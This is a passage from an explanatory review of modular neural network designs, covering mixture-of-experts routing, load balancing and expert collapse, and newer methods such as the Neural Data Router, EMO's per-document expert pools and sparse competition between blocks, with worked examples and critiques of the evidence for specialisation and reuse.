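Smaller circuits should be easier to inspect, but their size may be largely a result of the penalty. With four equal groups, three-quarters of the possible links in a layer run between groups, and training makes most of them weak enough to remove. A useful control would be a network with as many weak links placed at random. If its circuits were just as small, the benefit would come from having fewer important weights, not from the groups.

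## Networks with separate parts that must learn what each part does

In the networks that Golechha and colleagues trained, every group of neurons processed every input, so all the groups could learn the same job. A designer can make this less likely by adding a router, which sends each input to only some of the network's parts. The network must then learn what each part does. Parts trained this way often specialise, but a router alone is usually not enough to make them do so.

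### From mixtures of experts to competing modules

In 1991, Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts, which combines the outputs of several networks, called experts:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for the input $x$, and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the router gives that output. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes soft routing, where every expert can contribute a little, from hard routing, which selects some experts and ignores the rest. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built language models with up to thousands of experts and ran only a few of them for each word. They wanted to enlarge a model without a matching increase in computation, and modularity was a possible side effect.

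Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, wanted the parts to be reusable. Their networks draw on a pool of modules that can serve several layers or time steps, so the same module can work in more than one place. Training alternates between two stages:

1. For some of the training examples, sample a few selections of modules from the router, and keep the one that best explains the right answer.
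2. Train the modules on the examples assigned to them, and train the router to predict the assignments.

In a simple test, half the inputs needed a rotation and the other half needed rescaling. A network with two modules learned to use one for each operation, without labels showing which inputs belonged together. On English text, choosing one of 15 modules for each word gave better predictions than using three fixed modules for every word. Some modules specialised in numerals or the beginnings of sentences. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the modular network fitted the training images better but did no better on new ones, because the router, which chooses the modules, overfitted.

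Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divided a recurrent network into modules that compete for the input. They point out that an ordinary recurrent network could keep $k$ processes fully separate only by setting a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its connections to exactly zero, which is 80% for five processes. In their design, each module uses attention to measure how relevant the current input is to it. The modules with the highest relevance read the input, update their state and collect information from the other modules, while the rest keep their state unchanged.

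In one test, the network had to remember a short sequence through 50 blank steps and then repeat it. It still did this perfectly when the researchers increased the blank steps to 200, while an LSTM failed. The result held for several numbers of active modules. The number of active modules did matter on another task, recognising digits at a higher resolution than in training. Accuracy was 73% with four of six modules active but only 43% with five. The better LSTM reached 52%.

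These modules don't guarantee reuse. Each has its own weights, so if two modules track different bouncing balls, both have to learn the same laws of motion. Attention could instead send information about different balls to the same module, but Goyal and colleagues tested how well the networks predict the balls' movement, not whether one module handles several balls.

### How a few experts end up with all the work

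Routers tend to send most examples to a few experts, a problem called collapse. This happens because an expert that receives more examples improves faster, so the router sends it even more.

For example, suppose two experts share 100 examples in each round of training. If the router's score for expert A exceeds its score for expert B by $d$, A receives a share of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose also that an expert's score rises by 1 for every 50 examples it trains on. If A starts with a small random lead of 0.2, it receives 55 examples and B receives 45. The ten extra examples increase A's lead by 0.2, so it receives 60 examples in the next round. In the following rounds it receives 69, 82, 95 and 99. Expert B receives too few examples to catch up, even if it could have become just as good.

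The usual remedy is load balancing, a penalty for using experts unequally. Shazeer and colleagues penalise

$$L_{\text{importance}}=w\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of importance}}{\text{mean importance}}\right)^2$$

where an expert's importance is the sum of its router weights over a batch of examples, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. If we use the number of examples as the importance, the first round above gives a squared ratio of (5/50)² = 0.01, and the last gives (49/50)² = 0.96. A second penalty balances the number of examples each expert receives, because one expert could get a few examples with large weights while another gets many with small weights.

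Without these penalties, the busiest expert in a model with 256 experts received 17.8 times the average load. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 39.8. With either penalty or both, the busiest expert received at most 1.5 times the average load, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so without the penalties, the other 224 experts did not improve predictions.

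*A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) lists many later models that use a balancing penalty. Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse without one by training the modules and the router for many steps before reassigning any examples. They found that collapsed networks fitted the data less well, so keeping all the modules in use did not mean accepting a worse fit.

Balancing how often experts are used does not ensure that they do different jobs. A router that picked experts at random would balance their use, but each expert would have to learn the whole task. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) similarly points out that several regularly used modules may still encode the same concept.

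### Comparing learned routing with perfect routing

It is hard to judge a router on real data because nobody knows the ideal division of labour. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore created tasks with known parts. In the simplest version, a network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that indicates which of $R$ rules applies. The right answer is

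$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

so each rule is a different weighted sum. The researchers compared four kinds of network of about equal size:

- A monolithic network has no separate modules.
- A modular network has one module per rule, and its routing can depend on both the numbers and the label.
- A second modular network bases its routing on the label alone, so the numbers can't distract it.
- A perfectly routed network always sends each rule to its own module.

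They also made versions for recurrent networks and for attention, where the rule can change from one position in a sequence to the next. They trained about 20,000 networks in all, with 2 to 32 rules and several network sizes.

They measured collapse and specialisation separately. One measure of collapse looks at the least used module, and one measure of specialisation looks at how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

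$$C_W=1-R\min_m p(m),\qquad S=1-\frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r}p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the work, $p(r)$ is how often rule $r$ applies, and $p(m,r)$ is how often they occur together. Both measures are best at 0 and worst at 1. The table gives their values for three ways of dividing four equally common rules among four modules.

| Division of labour | Collapse ($C_W$) | Lack of specialisation ($S$) |
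|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module unused, another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The perfectly routed networks performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Networks with learned routing usually beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. They showed collapse and poor specialisation, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Perfect routing also helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well as modular ones, and sometimes better.

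Hiding the numbers from the router improved performance but increased specialisation only slightly. One likely reason is that every module also receives the label, so a single module can learn several rules. The loss then does not directly reward assigning one rule to each module.

Mittal and colleagues also prove that, with enough capacity, the modular networks can represent everything that the perfectly routed ones can, so training fails to find a good solution that exists. They showed this failure only for networks trained on the task alone, with soft routing and generic training settings, and they suggest load balancing as one possible improvement.

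### Letting data wait for the right step

A router of this kind decides which part processes an input. To reuse a part within a longer calculation, a network also has to deliver intermediate results to it at the right time. Csordás and colleagues suspect this is hard for ordinary networks. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) changed the Transformer to make it easier.

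They use the same layer at every step, so any operation the layer learns is available throughout a calculation. They also make the network at least as deep as the longest chain of dependent operations. The first new component is a copy gate, which lets a token's state pass through a layer unchanged:

$$h_{t+1}=g\odot u+(1-g)\odot h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u$ is the new state the layer computes, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. The gate $g$ keeps the old state when it is 0 and replaces it with $u$ when it is 1. In ((4×7)+2), for instance, the state for the addition can stay unchanged until the product has been computed. The gate can open at the right step because its value depends on what attention has collected from the other tokens. It starts at about 0.05, so an untrained network mostly copies the old state.

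The second component, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Ordinary attention compares all the tokens at once, so two equally good matches get equal weight. Geometric attention first estimates the probability $P_{ij}$ that token $j$ is a match for token $i$, then computes

$$A_{ij}=P_{ij}\prod_{k\text{ closer than }j}(1-P_{ik})$$

If the probabilities for three tokens, from nearest to farthest, are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. The nearer of the two good matches gets ten times the weight of the other. A network can therefore learn to look for the closest result without learning its exact distance, which changes with the length of the problem.

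The researchers trained networks on short problems and tested them on longer or more deeply nested ones. In the table lookup task, the network applies a series of functions to a symbol, with up to five functions in training and nine or ten in the test. The other tasks are nested arithmetic and ListOps, which nests operations such as finding the maximum or median of a list. Both have up to five levels of nesting in training and seven or eight in the test.

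| Network | Table lookup | Table lookup, reversed order | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 100% | 82% | 57% |
| Transformer with relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Neural data router | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The Transformer in the table also repeats a single layer, so sharing weights between steps is not enough. Both new components are also needed. On reversed table lookup, accuracy was 19% with only the copy gate and 15% with only geometric attention, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

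This is good evidence that better routing helps a network apply what it has learned in longer calculations. It is weaker evidence of distinct modules, because the layer has no separate parts for addition and multiplication, and the researchers did not test which weights each operation uses. Routing also doesn't solve every problem of reuse, since on CTL++ the same architecture often failed to combine two groups of functions when it had learned different representations of the same symbols for each group.

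### One pool of experts for each document

In a standard mixture-of-experts language model, the router picks experts separately for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that these experts mostly specialise in surface patterns. Grouping tokens by the experts that process them produced groups that corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles. A document on any subject contains all of these, so a user who only needs mathematics still has to load nearly the whole model.

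Load balancing can encourage experts to specialise in surface patterns. Many models balance their experts within small batches of only a few documents. If one of those documents is about algebra, sending all its tokens to mathematics experts would incur a large penalty. Specialising by type of word would not, because most documents contain a similar mix of word types. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the standard model in the comparison seems to have balanced its experts over larger batches and they still specialised in surface patterns. Nothing in its training rewarded using the same experts throughout a document.

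EMO adds this pressure by giving each document a pool of experts that all its tokens must share. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the router gives expert $i$ for token $t$, the pool for a document with $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal D=\text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest } \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(i)$$

The router then considers only experts in the pool and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

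$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal D}p_t(j)}\quad\text{if } i\in\mathcal D,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For example, suppose a document has three tokens, the model has four experts, and the pool has room for two.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
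| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The third token would have gone to expert 4, but now goes to expert 2, with a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool train on the same kinds of text. The researchers don't label any subjects and assume only that the tokens of one document usually belong together.

Load balancing within small batches would work against the pools, because it spreads a document's tokens over many experts. EMO therefore adds up expert use over a much larger set of documents before applying the penalty

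$$L_{\text{LB}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $P_i$ is its average probability. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if all are equally busy and 4 if one does everything. A document can now use a few experts heavily as long as other documents use different ones. Training was unstable when the researchers balanced small batches instead.

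They also chose a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts up to all of them. In smaller trial runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 worked well with about 32 experts, but with eight experts or all of them it scored 4 to 5 points lower than the model trained with varying pool sizes.

### What EMO can do with a fraction of its experts

The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. It has 128 experts per layer, one of which is always active. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data.

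To make a smaller model for one subject, the researchers ran a few example questions through EMO, kept the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer, and removed the rest. A single example question could be enough if it came with several solved ones. The table gives scores without further training. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

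| Test | Standard model, all experts | EMO, all experts | EMO, 25% of experts | EMO, 12.5% of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Nine other multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | – | – |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | – | – |

On the subject tests, EMO lost about 1 point when a quarter of its experts were kept and about 3 points when an eighth were kept. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the 15-point loss leaves the standard model barely better than chance. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts did not fix this, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

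The EMO paper's claim that the full model matches the standard one is roughly right, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five rows in the table. The averages for MMLU and MMLU-Pro also leave out the "other" category, a mixture of subjects. In the smaller trial runs, subsets of EMO did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. We should expect this if the experts are specialised, because a mixed test needs many of them.

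EMO's experts also correspond to recognisable subjects, most clearly in later layers. Tokens grouped by their experts fell into categories such as health, US politics and film reviews, and most tokens from a document fell into the same group. Introducing pools late in training can make a standard model somewhat more modular, but it works less well than using them from the start. When the researchers introduced pools only in the last 50 billion tokens, a model with an eighth of its experts scored 35.4 on MMLU, compared with 39.9 when pools were used throughout.

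These tests show that a subset of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the full model needs that subset. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in dense models without such pools. Standard experts may therefore also contain neurons specialised by subject, but these may be scattered over too many experts for a small subset to be enough.

Shared pools may discourage reuse. The subsets for history and physics both need grammar and general vocabulary. The attention layers and the always-active expert can supply some of this, and the two subsets can have other experts in common. But if they don't overlap enough, several experts have to learn the same skill. Measuring how much each subject's loss depends on experts that other subjects also use would help distinguish sharing from duplication.

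### Competition without a separate router

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer of an image classifier into $K$ blocks of neurons. For each image, they keep only the block with the strongest overall activity, without using a router network to choose it. The other blocks output zero, so the classification loss trains only the selected block in that layer.

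To make the blocks specialise, they convert the blocks' activity into probabilities $q(x)$ and add the loss

$$L_{\text{route}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\bar q$ is the average of their probabilities, and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one block has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all blocks are equally likely. The first term rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the blocks across the batch.

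With four blocks, sending every image to the same block makes both entropies 0, so the loss is 0. Spreading every image evenly over the blocks makes both entropies 1.39, so they cancel and the loss is again 0. The loss reaches its minimum, −1.39, when each image goes to a single block and each block gets a quarter of the images. The loss doesn't use the class labels.

On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, a network with four blocks reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and its block was 0.65 out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in a network trained with Golechha's reward for preset groups. Similar classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

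With four blocks, competition was also about as accurate as a learned router with load balancing, but with 16 it did better, at 56.8% against 51.0%. Running only one block during training was important. When all the blocks stayed active, they still specialised in different classes but worked poorly on their own.

Ablation gave less impressive results than mutual information. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block it used most, removed one block at a time, and compared the fall in accuracy on that block's classes with the fall on all other classes. The table shows the difference in percentage points for two successive layers.

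| Network | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Reward for preset groups | 21.9 | 13.9 |

In the earlier layer, removing a block affected classes hardly more selectively than in an ordinary network, even though the choice of block was far more informative about the class. The evidence for specialisation is better in the later layer. The network trained for preset groups also had large differences, but most of its classes depended on only a few blocks, whereas competition divided the classes evenly among the blocks.

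Like EMO's pools, this competition may reduce reuse, because the blocks for dogs and the blocks for vehicles must each learn any feature that both need in that layer. Earlier layers stay shared, so their features can limit this duplication.

### How much is learned and how much is supplied

In all these networks, the designer decides more than the number of parts. The table separates the designer's decisions from those left to training.

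| Network | Supplied by the designer | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Modular networks | A pool of modules and how many to use at once | Each module's job and when to use it |
| Recurrent independent mechanisms | Separate modules, of which only some are active | When each module is active and what it reads |
| Neural data router | One layer for every step, the gate and the preference for near matches | The operations and their order |
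| EMO | Experts, load balancing and one pool per document | Which kinds of text share experts |
| Sparse competition | Blocks, one active block per image and balanced use | Which images each block handles |

Specialisation is partly learned in these networks. EMO learned which experts to use for health, and the competing blocks learned which images show dogs, without labels for these groupings. But both needed a pressure to specialise in addition to the ordinary loss, and document boundaries already give strong evidence about which tokens belong together.

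Reuse comes much more from the design. The neural data router can apply an operation at any step because its designers gave every step the same weights. In EMO, as in an ordinary Transformer, a later layer can't reuse a part of an earlier one. Kirsch and colleagues' design has a shared pool of modules that could allow this, but they did not test whether a module did the same job in different layers.

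In one version of sparse competition, the designer chooses the number of blocks, but training sets their widths. The blocks have soft edges, and one can grow only if others shrink. With four blocks, this raised the mutual information between class and block from 0.41 to 0.64 with almost no change in accuracy.
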